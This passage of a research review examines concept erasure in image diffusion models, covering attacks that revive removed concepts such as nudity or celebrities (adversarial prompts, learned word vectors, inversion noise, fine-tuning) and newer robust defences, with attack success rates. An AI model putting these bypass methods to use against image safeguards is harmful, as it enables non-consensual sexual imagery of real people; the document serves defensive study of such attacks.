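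In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much stronger grounds for doubt. They applied inversion to a U-Net with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still got recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift. A successful reconstruction therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model has kept a concept.

Their remedy was to examine the path between picture and noise. As a program adds noise to a picture, the squared length of the latent should change in a predictable way:

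expected ‖z‖² = a·‖z₀‖² + (1 − a)·16,384

Here z₀ is the clean latent, and a falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. If ‖z₀‖² is 12,000, the expected squared length rises to 14,192 at a = 0.5. In the random network, the squared length fell instead. TINA+ penalises paths whose squared length falls far below the expected value, and with this penalty the three example pictures from the random network no longer passed the celebrity detector.

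The protected models still failed under the stricter test. TINA+ uses an empty prompt, so the text has no part in the recovery. The figures are attack success rates for two removal methods and three concepts, one of which is a fish, the tench:

| Method and removed concept | UnlearnDiffAtk prompt | Learned vector | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| ESD, Van Gogh | 32% | 8% | 60% |
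| ESD, tench | 46% | 40% | 64% |
| STEREO, nudity | 25% | 17% | 97% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| STEREO, tench | 2% | 2% | 66% |

STEREO blocked almost every prompt-based attack, but TINA+ still bypassed it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly cut the link between text and image and leave the visual knowledge in place. They also report that the recovered paths activate concept-specific features inside the model.

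This is good evidence, but a random network is a weak control. A stronger one would be a network trained to generate images in general but never trained on pictures of a tench. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, which show many things absent from any model's training data, so such a network might well reconstruct a tench from sufficiently detailed noise. TINA+ shows that a STEREO model can still render a tench when the starting noise supplies the details, but not whether it could produce one without them.

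### Switching features back on

The newest test examines activity inside the network. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the original and protected models on pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", to find features that responded less to the concept after its removal. They then added the original response back while the protected model generated new scenes, and did the same with randomly chosen features as a control.

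In 40 of the 67 tested combinations of a concept and a removal method, the chosen features brought the concept back clearly more often than random ones did. This happened in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. With UCE, for example, the detector found cats in 76% of images (none with random features) and nudity in 59% (5% with random features), but Van Gogh's style in only 15%.

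These numbers are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues reported the better of two results for each combination and chose parts of the procedure after seeing some test results. When they fixed the whole procedure in advance and generated new pictures of cats with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for the control. Some images contained cat fur but no cat.

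The added features also come from the original model, and they can produce the concept even when it isn't in the prompt. So here too, some of the information comes from outside the protected model. Shi and colleagues say it is still unresolved how much information a protected model retains.

A single learned word was enough to bring back most concepts removed with UCE and ESD, so the results from I2P and ordinary prompts were clearly misleading. The evidence for STEREO and gradient ascent is more ambiguous. Most of the tests that defeat STEREO supply a great deal of information about the picture.

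### What about a user who can only type?

The vectors, half-made images and starting noise can't be typed into a text box. A typed prompt can only combine the roughly 49,000 tokens in the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder, while a learned vector can lie anywhere between them. Recovering a concept with such a vector shows that the concept is still in the weights, but not that any sentence would produce it.

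Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared the different routes on the same protected models. They removed ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and used an object detector to count how often each one reappeared. The original model drew the requested object 96% of the time. Receler is a removal method that trains against adversarial prompts:

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
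|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Vector learned on the protected model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Starting noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Starting noise from the protected model, empty prompt | 93% | 95% | 94% |

Only the first two rows apply to someone who can only type prompts. ESD failed on two thirds of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but Receler did no worse on them than on ordinary prompts. Judging Receler by the last row would greatly overestimate the risk from typed prompts.

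Weng and colleagues call the rows with the original model "black-box" because the attacker never sees the protected weights. The attacker still needs a way to submit a vector or starting noise, which an ordinary text box doesn't provide. Against ESD and UCE, vectors learned from the original model succeeded less than half as often as those learned from the protected model. Slightly altering the example pictures closed part of that gap, raising the rates to 74% for ESD and 54% for UCE, but it barely changed the rate for Receler.

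A model that passes the vector tests may still fail against typed prompts, because a low score may only mean that the search was poor. In theory, the search could find the vectors for real words, but in practice it can miss vectors that work. In Lu and colleagues' tests, learned vectors recovered 0.6% of the concepts removed by gradient ascent, while UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts recovered 6.5%. Xiang and colleagues got Van Gogh's style out of ESD 8% of the time with a vector and 32% of the time with prompts.

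The other rows of the table matter because many services accept more than text. Image editors often start from a user's picture, and some convert it into starting noise by inversion. Receler's resistance to adversarial prompts would help little in these cases. The user must already have a picture of the concept, so they see nothing new, but they may be able to produce altered images of a real person or a copyrighted character.

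The prompt still affected how often the concept returned in these tests. With starting noise from the protected model, the concept returned more than 92% of the time when the prompt was empty, and less often, though still more than half the time, when the prompt named the concept. The name triggered the edit, much as the input-filter hypothesis predicts.

Weng and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, IRECE. At one step during generation, it uses cross-attention to find the parts of the latent that match the removed concept and replaces them with fresh noise. With an empty prompt and starting noise from the protected model, IRECE lowered the rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler. A hosted image editor could use IRECE without retraining its model.

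## Can concept removal be made robust, and at what cost?

Older removal methods mostly train the model on the concept's name, so a different input can bring the concept back. In adversarial training, developers look for such inputs and train the model not to produce the concept from them either. This makes attacks much harder, but it takes longer and can damage abilities the model should keep. Several methods from 2026 try to provide similar protection with fewer of these drawbacks.

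### Adversarial training

The program alternates two steps:

1. Search: it keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the input that best revives the concept.
2. Training: it changes the weights so that this input no longer works, then searches again, because the changed model may have a new weak spot.

One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another. The outer one changes the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

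‖e_new(z,c\*) − target‖² + λ·‖e_new(z,r) − e_old(z,r)‖²

The inner one finds c\*, the input c that minimises

‖e_new(z,c) − e_old(z,name)‖²

- e_old is the noise prediction of the original model, and e_new that of the model in training.
- "name" is an ordinary prompt for the concept. The search wants an input that makes the new model predict what the original predicted for that prompt.
- The target is what the new model should predict instead. Many methods use the target from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which points away from the concept.
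- r is a prompt for something the model should keep, and λ sets how much that matters.

In the earlier example, the original prediction for the concept's name was 0.30 and the ESD target was −0.10. After ordinary removal, the name gives −0.10. The search might then find an odd string that still gives 0.28, and training moves that prediction to −0.10 as well. The next search might reach only 0.15.

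The search takes most of the time because the program repeats it throughout training. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026) timed one such method, AdvUnlearn, at 31 hours on a single graphics card, compared with one hour for ESD. A version with a much shorter search still took over five hours.

### The first generation

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 established the approach:

- RACE, by Kim, Min and Yang, searches for adversarial text embeddings while it fine-tunes the U-Net. To save time, it searches at a single noise level. Its developers reported that it cut attack success for nudity by 30 percentage points against the leading white-box attack.
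- RECE, by Gong, Chen and colleagues, builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE). After each edit, it calculates which embedding would revive the concept, then edits the cross-attention layers again. Both steps have exact solutions, so it needs no gradual training.
- AdvUnlearn, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains against adversarial prompts and also on ordinary prompts to protect image quality. Its standard version changes the text encoder, not the U-Net.
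- STEREO, by Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, alternates removal with searches for learned word vectors. It then uses the vectors it has collected in a final round of removal.

Xiang and colleagues tested three of these methods on nudity, with NudeNet as the detector. The figures are attack success rates, except for FID (lower is better):

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned vector | FID |
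|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97% | 100% | 32% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 51% | 76% | 75% | 13.6 |
| UCE | 30% | 79% | 49% | 14.3 |
| RECE | 11% | 63% | 67% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 23% | 77% | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 25% | 17% | 15.7 |

RECE resisted both kinds of prompt better than UCE but did worse against learned vectors. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded about a third as often against AdvUnlearn and STEREO as it did against ESD. Only STEREO also resisted learned vectors, the kind of input it was trained against.

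### AEGIS: changing the target

Li and colleagues' method, AEGIS, shares its name with Huang and colleagues' defence against visual synonyms but works differently. It keeps the adversarial search but changes what the model learns to predict.

The team started by observing that removing a concept by one name leaves the model's response to related words largely intact. When they removed "nudity" with ESD, the model's predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but much less for "sexual" and "erotic". They concluded that a single-word target was too narrow.

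AEGIS therefore replaces the concept's name in the ESD target with a learned vector, c′:

target = e_old(z) − η·(e_old(z,c′) − e_old(z))

During training, the program keeps adjusting c′ to reduce this sum:

‖e_old(z,c′) − e_new(z,name)‖² + ‖e_old(z,c′) − e_old(z,name)‖²

The target therefore depends on what both the original model and the model being modified associate with the name. Li and colleagues believe this brings c′ close to the centre of the group of related words. Their explanation is inconsistent, because an appendix describes c′ as far from that centre. The new target still helped in their experiments. With ESD, it cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 76% to 26%, without any adversarial prompts in training.

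To protect other abilities, AEGIS penalises changes to the weights instead of training on examples of things to keep. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the current ones, the penalty is ½‖θ − θ₀‖². Its gradient, g_r, points away from the original weights. Where this conflicts with the gradient for removal, g_e, AEGIS uses

g = g_e − ω·(g_e·g_r / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

This subtracts the part of the removal step that would move the weights further from their initial values. For example, if g_e = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), then g = (3, 0) at ω = 1 and (3, −0.5) at ω = 0.5. AEGIS starts with ω = 0, so that early training prioritizes removal, and raises ω later. When the two gradients don't conflict, AEGIS doesn't change g_e.

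The table shows attack success rates after AEGIS removed one concept at a time. Before removal, the FID was 16.7 for version 1.4 and 16.2 for version 2.1.

| Version and concept | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, nudity | 12% | 8% | 4% | 17.4 |
| 1.4, Van Gogh | 36% | 12% | 10% | 17.3 |
| 1.4, church | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.1 |
| 2.1, nudity | 36% | 27% | 13% | 17.1 |
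| 2.1, Van Gogh | 40% | 28% | 22% | 16.7 |
| 2.1, church | 34% | 16% | 24% | 16.7 |

For nudity on version 1.4, SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most to the concept, came closest to AEGIS. P4D succeeded against SalUn 20% of the time, but SalUn's ordinary pictures were much worse, with an FID of 33.6. Against STEREO, P4D succeeded 46% of the time.

AEGIS clearly did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Li and colleagues suggest that this version's different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate.

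Training took two hours, twice as long as ESD but far shorter than AdvUnlearn. The new target contributed most to robustness. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 52% of the time instead of 8%.

### TEA: making two kinds of prompt look alike

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), by Farashah and colleagues, trains the text encoder to give unsafe prompts embeddings similar to those of safe ones. It leaves the image network unchanged and doesn't require a search for adversarial prompts.

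A small second network, the discriminator, predicts from each token's vector whether the prompt was safe or unsafe. The text encoder is trained to make those predictions wrong. A separate loss term keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values, because otherwise the encoder could defeat the discriminator by producing similar vectors for every prompt. For nudity, the team used a language model to write 50 unsafe prompts and five safe counterparts for each.

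The method follows from a mathematical bound:

unsafe rate on concept prompts ≤ unsafe rate on safe prompts + ½·d

Here d measures how well the best possible classifier could separate the two sets of embeddings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If the best classifier flagged 55% of the unsafe prompts and 50% of the safe ones, d would be 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Unsafe prompts could then produce nudity at most five percentage points more often than safe ones.

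The bound holds for prompts from the same source as the ones used to measure d. An attacker looks for prompts unlike those, so the bound doesn't guarantee protection against attacks, and TEA's robustness has to be measured.

Farashah and colleagues used fixed lists of adversarial prompts on versions 1.4 and 3.5 Large. They compared TEA with SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding, and with DES, which also retrains the text encoder. The figures are attack success rates, except for the CLIP score (higher is better):

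| Version and method | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, no protection | 93% | 98% | 86% | 31.5 |
| 1.4, AdvUnlearn | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 29.2 |
| 1.4, DES | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 30.5 |
| 1.4, TEA | 1.2% | 0% | 2.2% | 30.7 |
| 3.5 Large, no protection | 43% | 38% | 47% | 32.3 |
| 3.5 Large, SAFREE | 23% | 27% | 26% | 31.9 |
| 3.5 Large, DES | 18% | 33% | 24% | 32.1 |
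| 3.5 Large, TEA | 5% | 6% | 11% | 31.1 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA was about as robust as AdvUnlearn and DES, so its main advantage there is that it trained in five seconds, compared with 90 seconds for DES and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. White-box attacks that could search against the protected model also succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods compared.

TEA's lead was much larger on version 3.5, where it retrains all three text encoders, each with its own discriminator. But more than half of these prompts failed even on the unprotected model, probably because they were found by searching against older models. A new search against the protected version 3.5 would be a harder test.

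The discriminator has to check every token in the prompt. Applying it only to the words that named the concept raised the MMA-Diffusion attack's success rate from 1.2% to 28%. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so "woman" in a prompt about a nude woman also carries some of the meaning of "nude".

### HiRM: changing early layers to alter the final meaning

High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM) also edits the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* builds on earlier findings that the first layers of CLIP's text encoder hold much of the information about visual attributes, while the last layers combine it into a complete meaning. HiRM changes only the weights in the first block of layers, but measures the result by the output of the last block.

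For a prompt that names the concept, training minimises the average over all tokens of

‖h_t − k·v_t‖²

where h_t is the final vector for token t, v_t is the direction it should take instead, and k sets the length. HiRM-R uses random directions. HiRM-S uses a meaningful substitute, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious substitute, so HiRM-S compares the embeddings of prompts with and without nudity, calculates the difference, and subtracts it from the embedding of a nude prompt. The Ring-A-Bell attack uses the same kind of difference to add a concept to a prompt.

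An experiment with HiRM-R shows why it helps to use the last block's output as the target. Using the first block's output instead reduced the nudity rate on a selection of I2P prompts to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for everyday captions fell from 31.0 to 18.7, meaning that the pictures no longer matched their prompts. With the last block's output, the nudity rate was 2.5% and the CLIP score was 30.1.

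On version 1.4, HiRM-S allowed at most about 1% of Ring-A-Bell attacks and 3% of MMA-Diffusion attacks to succeed. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searched for prompts against each protected model, succeeded 19% of the time against HiRM-S and 75% against ESD in the same tests. HiRM-S lowered the CLIP score from 31.5 to 30.6. Training HiRM takes 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 16.3 for ESD, because HiRM does not train the large image network.

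HiRM also works alongside removal methods that change the image network. On FLUX, ESD alone let 41% of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts through. Adding a text encoder already edited with HiRM-R reduced this to 13%, with almost no change in the CLIP score.

### VisualErase: training on edited pictures

Xiang and colleagues' VisualErase is designed to counter attacks that recover a concept without naming it. It trains the U-Net to turn partly formed pictures of the concept into specific safe pictures, instead of changing what a prompt means.

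The team first made pairs of pictures that were as similar as possible except for the concept. For Van Gogh's style, they turned each of 100 paintings into ten realistic images with the same layout. For nudity, they added clothes to 109 pictures and left everything outside the edited area unchanged.

Let x be the latent of the original picture and x′ that of the safe version. The program adds noise to the original:

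z = α·x + σ·ε

It then calculates which noise prediction would lead from z to the safe version:

target = (z − α·x′)/σ

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.50 in the original and 0.20 in the safe version, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.10. The noised value is then z = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict the added noise, 0.10. VisualErase trains it to predict (0.46 − 0.8 × 0.20)/0.6 = 0.50 instead, because denoising z with that prediction gives the safe value, 0.20.

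The model has to predict this target both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. To limit the damage, it is also trained to match the original model's predictions on noisy versions of the safe pictures.

Training with empty prompts did the most to block the TINA+ attack, which supplies chosen starting noise and no text. The attack recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time after training with captions alone, 2% of the time after training with empty prompts alone, and never after training with both. Training with both worsened image quality, raising the FID (lower is better) from 14.0 to 22.0, but training on the safe pictures lowered it to 14.7.

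VisualErase blocked all seven attacks on Van Gogh's style, including those using learned vectors. For Taylor Swift, the most successful attack worked 8% of the time. TINA+ succeeded 6% of the time against VisualErase, compared with 94% against STEREO.

For nudity, VisualErase's measured robustness depends on the detector. Under Xiang and colleagues' stricter check, every attack almost always failed. With NudeNet, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 31% of the time and TINA+ 20%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the UnlearnDiffAtk figure to false alarms. Also measured with NudeNet, STEREO was slightly more robust than VisualErase against UnlearnDiffAtk but almost always failed against TINA+.

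VisualErase took 14 minutes to remove Van Gogh's style, about half as long as STEREO took on the same hardware. Neither time includes preparing the training pictures. VisualErase also needs a suitable safe version of every picture, which is easier to define for a nude figure than for hate or harassment.

### Robustness against retained ability

The FID and CLIP score can miss much of the damage that concept removal does to unrelated concepts. In Xiang and colleagues' Van Gogh test, STEREO raised the FID by only 1.8 points and lowered the CLIP score by 0.6. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO models produced recognisable images of only about half of the unrelated concepts.

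The HiRM paper repeats Lu and colleagues' tests with half-made images and added noise, and compares HiRM-S with their published figures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept, and how often it recognised other objects:

| Method | Removed concept, half-made image | Removed concept, added noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 43% | 22% | 75% |
| RECE | 37% | 13% | 72% |
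| Task vectors | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| HiRM-S | 9% | 7% | 81% |

HiRM-S kept far more of the model's other abilities than STEREO, but STEREO resisted both attacks better. HiRM-S did better than UCE on all three measures. The 81% may be a little high. In earlier papers, the unprotected model scored about 78% on nine of the same ten objects plus one other, so some of the gap between HiRM-S and the others may come from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

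Even so, the result suggests that a robust method can have smaller side effects than STEREO. AEGIS and VisualErase are harder to judge on this point because their papers give FID and CLIP scores on everyday captions but don't report how well the models can still draw related concepts.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores for AEGIS, TEA, HiRM and VisualErase come from their own developers, and none of the four papers tests any of the other three methods. Comparing them through shared rivals doesn't work either, because the rivals' scores vary so much. These are attack success rates for nudity on version 1.4:

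| Method and attack | Li and colleagues | Farashah and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet | Xiang and colleagues, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, P4D | 88% | 26% | 69% | 4% |
| UCE, P4D | 94% | 33% | 76% | 7% |
| AdvUnlearn, P4D | 80% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| ESD, Ring-A-Bell | 70% | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| UCE, Ring-A-Bell | 33% | 22% | 30% | 8% |
| AdvUnlearn, Ring-A-Bell | 60% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

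Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net, but AdvUnlearn is much stronger in its standard version, which changes the text encoder. AEGIS's lead over AdvUnlearn therefore looks larger than it would against that version. Farashah and colleagues used existing lists of P4D prompts instead of running new searches. The last two columns show how much the results depend on the detector alone.

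A robust method should also withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The white-box attacks in these papers are partly adaptive, because they search for new prompts against the protected model, but they were designed for older defences. Even if they rarely succeed, an attack adapted to the new method might.

Some of the tests also resemble the training. VisualErase trains the model with an empty prompt, and TINA+, which comes from largely the same team, attacks it with an empty prompt. VisualErase didn't train on the attack's outputs, and its resistance to learned vectors suggests that the protection extends beyond empty prompts, but a new kind of attack on the image network would be a more informative test. HiRM-S uses an idea from Ring-A-Bell and does very well against Ring-A-Bell. The resemblance can't be the main reason, though, because HiRM-R doesn't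 use the idea and did about as well.

The first-generation methods have had more outside testing. It exposed STEREO's side effects and its weakness against TINA+, and *AutoPrompt*'s readable prompts defeated AdvUnlearn.

### Removing many concepts at once

Most robustness tests remove a single concept, but a company might want to remove nudity, several living artists and hundreds of celebrities from the same model. Farashah and colleagues removed up to ten celebrities with TEA. A detector recognised the removed people in fewer than 1% of images. It recognised other celebrities 89.8% of the time with the original model, 89.7% after one removal and 82.6% after ten.

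On the models with the ten celebrities removed, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 92% of the time against ESD, 76% against UCE, 6% against AdvUnlearn and 4% against TEA. With only 50 images per method, AdvUnlearn and TEA differ by a single image, but the gap between these two and the older methods is far too large to be chance.

HiRM did more damage to the remaining styles when its developers combined six separately trained edits, each removing one artistic style. On average, the combined model avoided the removed styles 88% of the time, but a classifier recognised the remaining styles in only 66% of images, compared with about 90% after a single removal. The developers averaged the six edits, and they expect better ways of combining them to reduce the damage.

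They also paired HiRM-S with SPEED, a method for removing many concepts from the U-Net. SPEED removed 50 celebrities and HiRM-S removed nudity. The combined model resisted nudity prompts about as well as HiRM-S alone, and a detector recognised the removed celebrities in fewer than 4% of images. But the detector recognised other celebrities in only 79% of images, down from 88% with SPEED alone, even though HiRM-S had only been trained to remove nudity.

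## How much protection remains once the model can be downloaded?

Robustness tests usually leave the released weights unchanged, but someone who downloads the model can change both the weights and the program that runs them.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Affects every image | Lasts until someone trains the model on the missing content |
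| Prompt check | The operator applies it to every request | Optional |
| Negative prompt or safety guidance | The operator can fix the text and strength | Optional |
| Concept removal | Users can attack it only through the inputs they are allowed | Lasts until someone changes the weights |
| Image filter | The operator withholds the image | Optional |
| Limits on attempts, account suspensions | The operator can enforce them | None |

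Limits on attempts matter because many attacks fail repeatedly before they succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 500. A service can suspend an account after ten refusals, but someone running the model on a home computer is limited only by time and electricity.

An operator can also respond to a new attack by updating its filters for everyone at once. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, such as one with a concept removed, but can't change the copies people already have or make anyone switch. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL together had about five million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the start of 2025.

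*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, made users register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating its safeguards. Researchers still generated some explicit images with it, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence and an image filter, but couldn't enforce either when people ran the model on their own computers.

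Hosting helps only if the operator uses the control it provides. A later version of the same paper describes widespread misuse of the image editor in Grok, xAI's hosted assistant, which produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a human-verified attack success rate of up to 13% against the stricter closed systems DALL-E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, while the success rates of earlier attacks fell to near zero.

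### Retraining on the removed concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether a little further training could bring back a removed concept. They removed ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), then retrained the edited models in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, and here the pictures showed the removed concept. The second reversed ESD's own training to strengthen the model's response to the concept's name instead of weakening it.

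The table shows how often a classifier recognised the objects, compared with 75% for the original model:

| Removal method | After removal | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 77% | 47% |
| UCE | 11% | 49% | 58% |

Retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card, but Liu and Zhang timed it only for the cassette player, which even the original model drew recognisably just 7% of the time.

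In the ESD models, reversed ESD produced objects that closely resembled the original model's, including detailed garbage trucks and springer spaniels. DreamBooth's images varied more and sometimes changed in style. DreamBooth restored the tench in only 20% of images from the ESD model, and in the UCE model it lowered accuracy on golf balls from 69% to 15%.

Reversed ESD also restored artistic styles. For the ESD models, the average CLIP similarity between the images and a description of the style returned to 0.217, close to the original 0.219. DreamBooth's scores are harder to believe because they average 0.67 and reach 0.97 for Caravaggio, whereas images that match everyday captions well usually score about 0.31. Liu and Zhang may have calculated DreamBooth's scores differently, so the scores are poor evidence that the revived styles were more faithful than the originals.

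Neither test clearly shows that the concept survived in the edited weights. DreamBooth supplies new pictures of the concept, so the model may have relearned it. The paper does not make clear which model supplies the training target for reversed ESD. An ESD model's response to the concept's name already points away from the concept, so strengthening that response would push the model further away. The near-complete recovery therefore suggests that the target came from the original model.

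This hardly matters to a developer who wants the removal to last, because the concept came back either way. Kumari and colleagues' warning about retraining was more accurate than the ESD team's claim that removal was permanent.

### Retraining on something else

A removed concept can also return by accident. People often fine-tune a downloaded model for purposes unrelated to what its developers removed. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) simulated this by removing concepts with seven methods and then fine-tuning each model on other members of the same category. For example, after removing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities.

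The table shows how often the removed content appeared in images from version 1.4, before and after fine-tuning. The objects were cars, ships and birds. The unsafe content was self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, as classified by Q16.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
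| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

This is much better evidence that the concepts were still in the model, because the new pictures did not show the removed celebrities. ESD and EraseDiff, which rely on fine-tuning, lost nearly all their effect on objects. UCE and MACE, which calculate new cross-attention weights directly, lost much less. UCE's stability on unsafe content is weak evidence of protection, since about 65% of its images were unsafe to begin with.

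Some fine-tuned models produced a removed object in response to a prompt for a different one, such as a car when prompted for an airplane. In a simplified mathematical model, Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning always recovers some of a forgotten concept if it pushes the weights in directions that overlap with that concept's. Training on new faces would probably push the weights in directions that overlap a good deal with those needed to draw a forgotten face.

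Retraining on less closely related pictures has a smaller effect. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model a particular dog from four pictures. DreamBooth raised the success rate for guns from 2% to 24% for ESD, but only from 8% to 10% for UCE. Two other fine-tuning techniques raised ESD's rate to 6% and 10%. After retraining, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD rose from 20% to 51%, while P4D's fell from 47% to 24%.

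### Can removal survive retraining?

Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes some of the model's attention heads. After someone fine-tunes an edited model, these stable heads produce outputs closer to the original model's than other heads do. Their method, SHACE, therefore keeps the 30 most stable heads fixed during removal, so the edit goes into other weights. After training on the dog, the success rate for guns was 6%, compared with 34% with no heads fixed.

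Fixing some heads may matter more than choosing the most stable ones. With 30 random heads fixed, the rate after retraining was only 4%. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often against that version than against SHACE (42% compared with 16%), but most of the gap existed before retraining.

SHACE is meant for users who fine-tune a model on something other than the removed concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither it nor other removal methods can guarantee protection against someone who trains directly on that concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports negligible recovery of nudity after brief retraining on nude images. This is useful against casual attempts, but a user with their own computer can train for longer.

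Immunization, a related approach, prepares a model before release to resist harmful training. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tested four such methods and found that protection weakened substantially when the attacker's data, training technique or starting weights differed from what the defender had expected. An attacker can choose a training method after the developer has settled on a defence and released the model.

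### How do people obtain harmful images?

Someone who wants a harmful image doesn't need to retrain a model, because others share models they have already fine-tuned. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 variants labelled as depicting a celebrity, with about 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRAs, small add-ons to a base model. They looked more closely at some 2,000 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that imitate real people and found that 96% depicted women. These figures count models and downloads, not images, and not every variant was meant for sexual content.

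*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of the paid requests on Civitai were for LoRAs. A buyer can use a LoRA to make any number of images and can pass the file on to others.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days collecting 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people from a 4chan board. They classified 56% as depicting people who were not celebrities. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion or SDXL. Users had also shared links to 4,216 fine-tuned models, including 1,451 that their publishers described as explicit. The researchers saw only a few cases of people getting past the restrictions of general-purpose services.

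Websites that make such images for their users are another common route. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the research company Graphika of more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Cui and colleagues could not see what these sites or private groups produced, so the relative size of these routes is unknown. Their detector may also have attributed some images to the wrong model.

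Even so, the available evidence suggests that adversarial prompts account for little of this kind of abuse. Someone who has a model that produces explicit images on request has no reason to search for an adversarial prompt that makes a protected model do the same. This evidence concerns sexual images of real people and is much less informative about violence or hate.

Prompt attacks matter more when a company runs a protected model as a service, because its users can't switch to another copy of the weights. Researchers can also use these attacks to test whether a removal method blocks more than a concept's name. But when anyone can download the model, lowering an attack's success rate from 30% to 3% may do little to prevent deliberate misuse if unprotected variants are just as easy to get.

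### Does filtered training data discourage misuse?

Stable Diffusion 2 offers some evidence that it does. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants on Civitai that carried a "not safe for work" label:

| Base model | Explicit variants | Explicit variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Version 2 (filtered data) | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 2 had few variants of any kind, which is partly why filtering looks almost completely effective in the first column. The ratios imply roughly 900 other variants for version 2 and 76,000 for version 1. Filtering was associated with a drop of a little more than half in the ratio. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make explicit images, so filtering may be partly responsible for its unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design or users' preferences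 may also have contributed.

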